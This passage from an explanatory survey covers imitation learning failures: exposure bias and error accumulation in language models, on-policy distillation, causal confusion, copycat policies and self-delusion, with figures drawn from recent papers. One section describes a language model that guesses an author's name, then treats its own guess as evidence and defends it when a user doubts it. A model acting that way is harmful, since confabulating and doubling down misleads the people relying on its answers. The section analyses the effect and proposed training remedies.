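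Some systems therefore keep the demonstrator involved. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* describes Sirius, which keeps learning from human interventions while the robot works. Such a system needs people who remain available, can still do the task, and would correct the robot the same way as before. Cohen and colleagues instead design an imitator that operates in a single unending run and can always ask the demonstrator, but does so less and less often.

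## Error accumulation in language models

Language models learn from text that others wrote, but when they answer a question, they continue their own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this problem "exposure bias", and it is a form of covariate shift.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, studied a small model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from a larger one. They compared its next-token probabilities after its own text with those after the larger model's text. The difference grew as the text got longer. This alone is weak evidence of harm, since two correct solutions to the same problem can also become less alike as they get longer.

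### The argument that long answers must fail

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that exposure bias dooms models that write one token at a time. Suppose each token is right with probability p, errors are independent, and one error spoils the answer. The chance that an answer of H tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = p^H

The length at which this chance falls to one half is

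H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 this 50% horizon is about 69 tokens, and for p = 0.999 it is about 693. Better training lengthens the horizon, but for any p below 1 the chance of success still goes to zero as the output grows. LeCun's slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, states the assumption that errors are independent.

The same formula also supports a more hopeful conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps but makes the horizon ten times longer.

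### Is the error rate constant?

Data on AI agents allow a rough test of the first premise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person takes to do it. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length. Toby Ord proposed this model but gave it up in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that the curve has an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

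The table shows what these values imply if all three have the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and worse on short ones. The task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is especially hard to estimate. A curve that fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's gives a length 20 times as long as his does.

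The failure rate per step can fall as tasks get longer even if agents don't become more careful or correct their mistakes. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of error per step and the other half 0.1%. The average success rate is 72% at 69 steps and 25% at 693 steps. A constant error rate that gave 72% at 69 steps would give only 4% at 693. The failure rate appears to fall because the long tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easy kind.

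The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

### What if the model can correct itself?

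The second premise is that no error is ever repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing it with a model in which a run can leave the right track and return to it. If the chance of leaving is e per step and the chance of returning is r, the share of time on track settles at

r / (r + e)

If a model has a 0.1% chance of going off track at each step (e = 0.001) and, once off track, a 5% chance of recovering at each step (r = 0.05), it is on track about 98% of the time, however long the run lasts. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 10,000 steps would be about 1 in 22,000. Miranda proposes testing this with a program that checks each step of a proof, but reports no results yet.

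Recovering from errors changes the chance that a run ends well, but the chance of a run with no errors is still p^H. Errors along the way don't matter in a mathematical proof if the final version is correct, but an agent that sends emails or deletes files can make errors that it cannot undo.

The formula is nearly true by definition if the error rate e counts only errors that go uncorrected. But it then no longer sets a limit on output length, because e falls as models get better at finding and fixing their mistakes.

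### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent, using a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and reports the new running total. In the first experiments, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

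Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain an error.

The researchers also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong, so an old error did not count again. Accuracy still fell as the run went on.

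Accuracy could have fallen because the text was getting longer or because it contained more errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

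Increasing model size improved accuracy over long tasks but did not reduce self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models predict likely text, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. They compare it with persona drift, the gradual change in the character a model presents. If they are right, a better predictor of text could be more prone to the problem.

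Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to do so with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that the rewards made the models less likely to continue a pattern. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason from scratch each turn. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

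Other remedies had mixed results. Showing models only the latest turns helped, but this works only if the task does not depend on earlier ones. Telling models to recheck their totals sometimes used up the available space and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

The running-sum task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests of agents. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in the three tests resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because it is often unclear which step in these runs was wrong.

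### Long tasks in late 2026

The scores in that study date from September 2025. When models had to add up many numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested managed no more than six steps.

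Models have since improved a great deal, both with and without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concludes that this OpenAI model's 50% time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work when it answers immediately.

With reasoning and tools, the horizon is far longer. METR's figure for GPT-5 in 2025 was 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). METR then added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and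 that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026).

These results refute the claim that models that write one token at a time must fail at long tasks. If an agent writes a million tokens per task and succeeds half the time, it averages fewer than one fatal error per million tokens. It seems much more likely that agents make many errors and repair most of them, for instance by running a program and reading the error message, than that they make so few.

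Models have more trouble correcting an error when nothing reveals it. In the same update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR measures success, not fidelity to a demonstrator. Developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, so the models' success does not show that imitation alone would have been enough.

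### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation deals with exposure bias during training. The demonstrator is a large language model, the teacher, and the imitator is usually a smaller one, the student. One round goes as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes, for each token in that answer, the probability that it would have written the same token after the same text.
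3. Each token gets a score, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The training program changes the student's weights to make tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the score is −2.3. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher 60%, the score is +1.1.

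Like DAgger, on-policy distillation trains the student in situations that the student itself reached, with feedback from the teacher on each one. The teacher can score thousands of tokens at once without tiring. However, it usually scores the student's action, whereas a DAgger demonstrator supplies the action it would take. DAgger also keeps the data from all earlier rounds, which its no-regret proof relies on, while on-policy distillation normally uses only newly generated answers.

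The scores, summed over each answer and averaged over the student's answers, equal the negative KL divergence from student to teacher (reverse KL), which heavily penalizes outputs the teacher would almost never produce. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the simplified update used in practice treats the preceding text as fixed, so it does not penalize a token for mistakes it leads the student to make later.

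The gains can be large. In that paper's main experiment, the teacher had 30 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME and HMMT, two mathematics competitions, and on HE+, a programming test. The average covers five tests in all.

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | HE+ | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 21.4 | 10.0 | 75.3 | 38.9 |
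| Student after | 48.0 | 27.1 | 77.2 | 55.3 |
| Teacher | 62.8 | 44.2 | 86.6 | 68.7 |

The student closed about 55% of the average gap. But a student can give better answers without closely copying its teacher. In a related run with smaller models, the divergence between student and teacher had fallen by only about 20% when the student stopped improving.

### When the teacher gets lost too

The same paper found that most of the useful feedback comes early in an answer. Training on only the first 30% of tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing.

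To find out why, the researchers had the teacher finish answers that the student had begun. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right result, until it did hardly better than the student. The teacher also faces covariate shift, since it rarely encounters text like the student's. In DAgger's terms, recoverability is poor, so the teacher's guidance helps little after a bad start.

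One remedy is to give later tokens less weight as the disagreement between the two models accumulates. With the 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the AIME 2025 score by 6.9 points after ten training steps but by only 1.7 points at the end, so it mainly sped up learning.

Another way to limit accumulated errors is to let the teacher step in as the student writes. In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher takes over when the student picks a token outside the teacher's most likely choices. It hands back control once it writes a token that is among the student's likely choices. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, this improved average accuracy in mathematics by 3.28 points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

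But a teacher that intervenes too soon brings back the original problem, because the student no longer trains on what follows its mistakes. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier method for this, since it replaced each bad token immediately. Their own method tolerates small deviations, and larger ones where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. When the student deviates too far, the method finds the earlier step where the teacher's confidence dropped most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before it. The training text keeps the student's error and adds the correction after it, so the student can learn to recognize and fix such errors. The average gain was about 3%.

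### Which of the teacher's mistakes the student copies

A faithful student would also copy its teacher's mistakes. To test whether students do, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers in *ErrOPD* to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers. The students almost never made this mistake at first. The researchers then compared two versions of on-policy distillation, both using the student's own answers.

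The students' error rate rose by less than 0.05 percentage points in 42 training steps with the usual divergence, from student to teacher, and by 13 to 23 points with the divergence from teacher to student. The second version is closer to DAgger, because the teacher supplies the token it would have written at each position and the student learns to predict it.

The difference arises because the usual method can barely reinforce what the student hardly ever does. Let p be the student's probability of making the error and q the teacher's. In a simplified model, the log-odds of the error, log(p/(1 − p)), change at a rate proportional to

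- p(1 − p) · [ log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)) ] with the divergence from student to teacher
- q − p with the divergence from teacher to student

For q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the first expression is about 0.004 and the second is about 0.2, roughly 50 times larger. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the first kind of update to the size of the second, but only at the point where the list could end. The students then learned the error. The simplified model does not predict the exact speed of learning, but this experiment is good evidence that the size of the update matters.

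The usual method delays such errors more than it prevents them. When training continued for 210 steps, one student model came to make the error as often as the teacher in three of eight runs. When that student already made the error in as few as 0.11% of its answers, 42 steps brought it to at least half the teacher's rate. A test that always picks the most probable token can miss the error completely, because even the teacher ends the list correctly 80% of the time.

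Failing to copy the teacher is an advantage here. But the formula applies to good habits as well as bad ones, so a useful behavior that the student almost never shows should also spread slowly.

### On-policy expert corrections

Agents that fix software read files, run commands and edit code, sometimes for 80 turns. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how such an agent diverges from the expert it was trained to copy. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model made 50 runs on ten problems. At every turn, the researchers converted the history up to that point into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared the spread of these lists for student and expert.

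The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout, so the natural spread of long runs alone does not explain the growth. The growth may include harmless differences in approach as well as mistakes.

Plain DAgger is awkward here. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, explains that asking the expert for a single action at each turn is expensive, and that a single action cannot be tested by running the finished program. The team therefore has the expert take over once and finish the job:

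1. The student starts work on a problem.
2. At a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over. It receives the full history, rewritten in its own format, with no hint that another model produced it.
3. The expert continues to the end.
4. The researchers keep the run only if the repaired program passes all its tests, and discard runs with long repetitive stretches.
5. The student trains on the expert's turns but not on its own.

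Unlike on-policy distillation, having the expert take over from the learner doesn't require the expert's probabilities, so it works with commercial models that hide them. But it lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee, because the expert's actions determine which situations arise after the takeover.

The table shows results for the larger student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

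| Additional training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs, but training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs, without removing repetitive ones | 36.4% |

With about 3,000 runs in both cases, the larger student solved 20 more problems out of 500 when its training included corrections. That is a modest difference from a single comparison, though the smaller student also benefited. The improvement almost disappeared when the larger student also trained on its own turns. Every run had passed the tests at the end, but some contained loops and detours that made them poor examples.

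The corrections also go out of date as the student learns, because it stops making the mistakes in the recorded openings and begins to reach other situations. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new corrections in several rounds, as DAgger does, but their experiments used only one round.

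## Copying the wrong cause

An imitator can predict the demonstrator's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly and still fail as soon as it runs on its own. It may have learned to rely on something that merely accompanies the right action. The demonstrator may have acted on information that the imitator lacks. Or the imitator may treat its own earlier actions as if the demonstrator had chosen them, and draw false conclusions from them.

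### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well, but on the road only the second brakes for pedestrians. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light stays off until the car brakes. This is causal confusion, in which a learner predicts the demonstrator's action from something that accompanies it but does not cause it.

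The brake light predicts braking well because drivers brake for many steps at a time. If the driver was braking a tenth of a second ago, the light is on now and the driver is probably still braking. The earlier situation and action are confounders, meaning that they influence both the light and the next action. Once the imitator drives, its own previous action controls the light, so the light carries no information about pedestrians.

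De Haan and colleagues produced this effect on purpose by giving imitators the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. They tested a car that has to climb a hill (MountainCar), a one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games, where a small number on the screen showed the previous action. Other imitators had the same networks and demonstrations but did not see the previous action. All of them reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. The reward of imitators without the previous action approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the imitators that saw the previous action had lower held-out loss but also lower reward.

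De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment that showed the same pattern. A network given the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but collided about twice as often in the simulator.

Recordings alone may not show which inputs are causes. A standard statistical test checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous situation and action are known. In MountainCar, none of the inputs passed, so the result would be that nothing causes the driver's actions. The two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the action, and the hint shared 0.65. Given the previous step, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the physics of the car makes its present state follow almost entirely from the last one.

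The proposed repair is to experiment. With n inputs there are 2^n possible sets of causes, so de Haan and colleagues trained one network with a random set of inputs hidden at each training step. The result can act as a policy for any set. They then looked for the right set in two ways:

- They ran the policies for different sets and favored the inputs that went with high reward.
- They asked the demonstrator to label the situations in which those policies disagreed most.

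In MountainCar and Hopper, choosing by reward and choosing by labels both found the true causes. Choosing by reward took tens of runs. Choosing by labels took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do as well. In the Atari games, labels did not help, but choosing by reward removed the effect of the hint in two of the three games.

Choosing by reward requires a score for each run, which imitation learning usually lacks. The method also requires inputs that separate the causes of the demonstrator's actions from things that merely occur alongside them. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each one mixed the car's state with the hint, results got worse. Images are already mixed in this way, so for the Atari games the researchers first had to train another network to separate each image into parts.

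### Repeating the last action

An imitator can often infer the previous action from two successive camera frames, even when that action isn't supplied as an input. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every step of this recording correctly except the one where the car starts moving, but on the road it would never leave the light. They call this repetition the copycat problem, and they expect it when the demonstrator's successive actions are similar and the imitator's inputs reveal the previous action.

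Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six simulated robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of that for the demonstrator. The more predictable a clone was compared with its demonstrator, the smaller the share of the demonstrator's reward it earned.

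Their remedy adds a second network that tries to reconstruct the previous action from the imitator's internal features. Training penalizes the imitator for features that make this possible. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the imitator loses only information about the previous action that the next action doesn't also provide. The table gives average rewards for three of the robots, which could observe their joints' positions but not their speeds.

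| Robot | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | Clone with the remedy | DAgger, 100 questions | DAgger, 1,000 questions | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

A second observation helped here even without the remedy, because it reveals the speeds, but the clone lost much of the benefit. On Hopper, a simpler version of the remedy more than doubled the reward but raised the error on held-out recordings more than tenfold, so choosing between the two clones by prediction error would have meant picking the worse one.

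The remedy did little for policies that learn from images. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) therefore trained one network on past frames to predict only the change from the last action to the next. A second network chose the action from the current frame and the first network's features. Repeating the last action does not help predict the change, so those features contain little of the shortcut. The method did better than earlier remedies in a realistic driving simulator.

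Recorded drives are a weak test of whether a planner is just continuing the car's earlier motion, since doing that usually brings the car near the right place. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, kept the first second of real drives from a Waymo dataset and changed the destination. A planner trained by imitation reached 51% of the original destinations but only 21% of the changed ones.

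Much of that drop occurs because the planner chooses its path without knowing the destination. It proposes six paths and follows the most probable one. When it instead followed the path that ended closest to the destination, it succeeded in 31% of cases. The new destinations may also be harder to reach, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to copying alone.

The imitation planner had mostly failed by getting stuck. Adding reinforcement learning, with the destination as an input, raised the success rate to 50%. But collisions rose from 16% to 22% of drives, and the share of drives that left the road rose from 9% to 27%.

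Some recent robot policies depend too little on their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) applied the predictability test to diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, and found that their actions depended on earlier ones less than the demonstrator's did. Its remedy is to have the policy predict past actions as well as future ones. *BPP* (2026) found that this helps only on some tasks. According to that paper, long histories contain other misleading patterns besides past actions, and its method gives the policy only a few important past frames.

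*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained close to 200 policies on five tasks and found that longer histories did little harm and sometimes helped, given a suitable network and enough demonstrations. They propose training one policy on a curriculum of different history lengths, instead of a single length, when demonstrations are scarce.

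### When the demonstrator sees more than the imitator

An imitator can also fail because information it needs is missing, even if it uses no misleading input. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drivers filmed by a drone. The drone records positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car ahead, which the driver also watches.

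In their smallest example, the traffic ahead is in one of two states, and the tail light is on or off, each with equal chance. The driver accelerates for two of the four combinations, brakes for the other two, and always earns a reward of 1. They chose the combinations so that the driver accelerates half the time, whatever the traffic looks like from above. A learner that perfectly clones the driver from the drone's data therefore accelerates at random and earns 0.5 on average. Even unlimited recordings would not improve it, because its action frequencies already match the driver's in every situation it can distinguish.

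Missing information is sometimes harmless. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left or right depending on the song on the radio. An imitator without access to the radio can pick a side at random and reach the destination just as often. The tail light is different because it affects both what the driver does and how well each action turns out.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into an exact condition for a single decision, using a causal diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. They count imitation as possible if some rule, computed from the recordings, gives the same distribution of outcomes as the demonstrator in every world that fits the diagram. This is true if and only if some set of the imitator's inputs blocks every connection that remains between action and outcome after removing the arrows that lead out of the action. The imitator then copies the demonstrator's action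 frequencies given those inputs.

In the drone example, the path connecting the action to the outcome through the tail light stays open. In the radio example, the song affects the outcome only through the action, so there is no other path to block. Ordinary cloning meets the condition whenever the imitator sees everything that directly influenced the demonstrator's action and no hidden common cause remains.

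The condition depends only on the diagram. When it fails, the values in the recorded data sometimes still make imitation possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar criterion for a sequence of decisions, using the example of a car horn that a video recording doesn't capture.

Over a long run, a hidden fact may reveal itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study facts that stay fixed for a whole run, such as the speed at which a robot is supposed to move. The demonstrator knows the speed from the start, while the imitator has to work it out from feedback. It cannot match the demonstrator at first, but it may do so later. They prove that an imitator trained on its own runs can match the demonstrator's average reward over a long enough run under these conditions:

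- the imitator's inputs include the history of the run
- the history eventually identifies the hidden fact, or at least enough of it to act on
- the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's early mistakes at limited cost
- the learner can represent a policy that uses the history in this way.

Training can ask the demonstrator questions, as in DAgger, or it can adjust the imitator without asking any, until its runs resemble the demonstrator's in a chosen set of measurements. With questions, early mistakes drop out of the average loss per step, and that average is at most u times the error that remains late in the run, where u is the recoverability constant.

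For behavioral cloning, the corresponding limit is the sum of all errors in the run, including the early ones, and on some problems the loss is that large. Swamy and colleagues saw the difference with a simulated HalfCheetah that could observe only whether it was above or below its target speed. The clone performed worse when given the last five steps, even though they contain useful information, but DAgger did not. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden facts that change during a run and to disturbances that even the demonstrator cannot see.

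### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

Cloning can fail on such problems because the imitator draws the wrong conclusion from its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) explain it with a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and always makes a profit. A model learns to predict the trader from records of only the trades and profits.

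Suppose rises and falls are equally likely. When the model sees the trader buy, Bayes' rule gives

P(rise | buy) = P(buy | rise) · P(rise) / P(buy) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

This is correct, because the trader buys only before a rise. Now suppose the model trades in the trader's place. It has no information about the price, so it buys or sells with equal chance. If it applies the same formula to its own trades, it is certain that the price will rise when it buys and fall when it sells. It therefore expects a profit every time but makes one only half the time.

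The formula fails because P(buy | rise) = 1 describes the trader. The model buys with probability 0.5 whether the price is about to rise or fall, so the correct calculation is

P(rise | do(buy)) = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5

The notation do(buy) comes from the theory of causation and marks an intervention, an action that someone set without regard to its usual causes. In general, let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the imitator observes afterward. The two ways of updating are

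- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second rule leaves out P(a | θ), the demonstrator's probability of taking action a given θ. An imitator can therefore learn about the hidden fact θ from the results of its action, but not from having chosen that action. If the imitator can see θ, both rules give the same predictions and the problem disappears.

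Feedback does not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10%. Suppose an imitator happens to pull arm 3, which is a bad one, and gets nothing:

- If it takes its own pull as the demonstrator's, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any one other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6.
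- The missing payout lowers those odds by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

The odds on arm 3 have doubled even though it gave no reward. In one of the paper's sample runs, the imitator pulled a bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times. One of three such imitators settled on the best arm, and the other two settled on a wrong one. Three others that treated their pulls as interventions all came to favor the best arm.

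Swamy and colleagues compared the same two rules over 2,000 rounds at many noise levels. Both imitators calculated their probabilities exactly, so neither had any training error. The imitator that treated actions as interventions matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback contained any information. The one that treated them as evidence sometimes worked, but sometimes kept repeating its first arm, which was right only one time in five. A slight change in the noise could change the outcome.

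The odds calculation suggests why the boundary is so sharp. The error grows with every further pull if the imitator's own pull counts for more than the feedback, and fades if it counts for less. The calculation also fits the paper's finding that cloning worked over a wider range when the demonstrator made more mistakes. An unreliable demonstrator's choice is weaker evidence, so mistaking the imitator's own choice for the demonstrator's does less harm.

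Self-delusion and the copycat problem can look alike, since both can make a policy repeat itself. Swamy and colleagues treat the steering and braking habits that others have reported in driving policies as examples of the effect they study. They doubt that remedies based on recordings alone, such as the one by Wen and colleagues, can have strong guarantees.

### Doubling down on an invented fact

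The hidden fact can be something that the people who wrote a language model's training text knew but the model lacks. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that must name a research paper's author, is unsure, and happens to write "Maxwell".

Suppose the model gave Maxwell a 20% chance of having written the paper. In its training text, people who named an author had mostly looked the name up, so these statements were right, say, 95% of the time. When the model writes Maxwell's name, that adds no evidence, so the chance is still 20%. But if the model treats its own sentence like any other text, it continues as if the chance were 95%. It may then describe Maxwell's earlier work or defend the answer when a user doubts it. After several such sentences, the invented fact seems well supported, even though all the support comes from one guess.

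According to Ortega and colleagues, the effect is small when the text contains clear evidence about the hidden fact, as when the user has pasted in the paper's title page. They also warn that if a model's output is used to train later models, those models will learn its errors as if informed people had written them.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how much weight a model can give to a claim in its own reasoning. Researchers interrupted an agent that was choosing moves on a grid and added one sentence to its reasoning, which said that on a second look the agent's second choice was the correct move. The table covers the 201 cases in which that move differed from the one the agent eventually made without the sentence.

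| Probability of the agent's first choice before the added sentence | Cases in which the agent switched |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

Comparison with a neutral sentence of similar form indicated that the content of the inserted sentence mattered more than the interruption. The inserted sentence added no facts about the grid, so this result would be expected if the model treats its reasoning as a report from someone who has checked it. But the researchers wrote the sentence, and the model could see the grid. Self-delusion concerns a model's own guesses about things it cannot see, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of it.

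### Training the delusion away

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method they call counterfactual teaching, in which the imitator acts and the demonstrator, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what it would have done. The imitator's action goes into the history, and the demonstrator's answer serves as the label. In the stock example, suppose the same price movement also matters for the next trade. After the imitator buys, the demonstrator would recommend selling half the time, so the imitator learns that its own purchase is not evidence about the price.

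This procedure resembles DAgger, but the reason for it is different. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the demonstrator, whereas self-delusion remains even if those predictions are perfect.

Douglas and colleagues show that feedback from the world can replace the demonstrator. They trained a small transformer on records of programs opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches were the same in every game, while those for the other five changed. The programs knew the code and always succeeded, so the model learned that the lock opens once someone has set the last switches. When it played alone, it guessed those settings and still predicted success.

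The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The divergence between its predictions of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its rate of opening the lock barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model no longer predicted success as if its guesses were correct, but it still lacked the code. Starting with the demonstrations still helped, because a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

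### Expecting oneself to play badly

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden fact is how well the player will act later. It arises when someone trains a model on players of mixed or low skill and then asks it for the moves of a player who wins.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player chooses later. Any other sequence loses, so the best plan is to choose three diamonds.

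Suppose the training data comes from players who choose at random. A first diamond leads to a win only if two more follow, which happens a quarter of the time. The probabilities of winning by each route are

- diamond first: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8
- heart first: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Twice as many winners started with a heart as with a diamond, so a model asked for a winner's first move plays a heart with probability 2/3 and a diamond with probability 1/3. After a diamond, it always plays the next two cards correctly, because every winner who started that way did. It would win every game if it always started with a diamond, but it usually starts with a heart because the players in its data usually misplayed the cards that followed a diamond. It wins half its games after a heart, so overall it wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games.

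Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. Wins that open with a diamond and wins that open with a heart each make up a third of all games, so the next version starts with a diamond half the time and wins 75% of its games. Each further round doubles the odds of the diamond, and after ten rounds the model plays it first in 99.8% of games. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining always leads to an optimal policy if the first policy gives every action some chance in every situation and each round uses exact probabilities.

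They tested this on tic-tac-toe with a model trained on every possible game. Playing first against a random opponent, the model scored 0.71 when asked to win, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two rounds of retraining raised the score to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily over those rounds, but the theorem guarantees a steady fall only in the limit.

This failure is unusual in terms of fidelity. A plain clone of the random card players would not have this problem, because it would play at random as they do. The incoherence comes from asking for success, and fixing it produces a player that resembles the original players less and less.

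### Which remedies work

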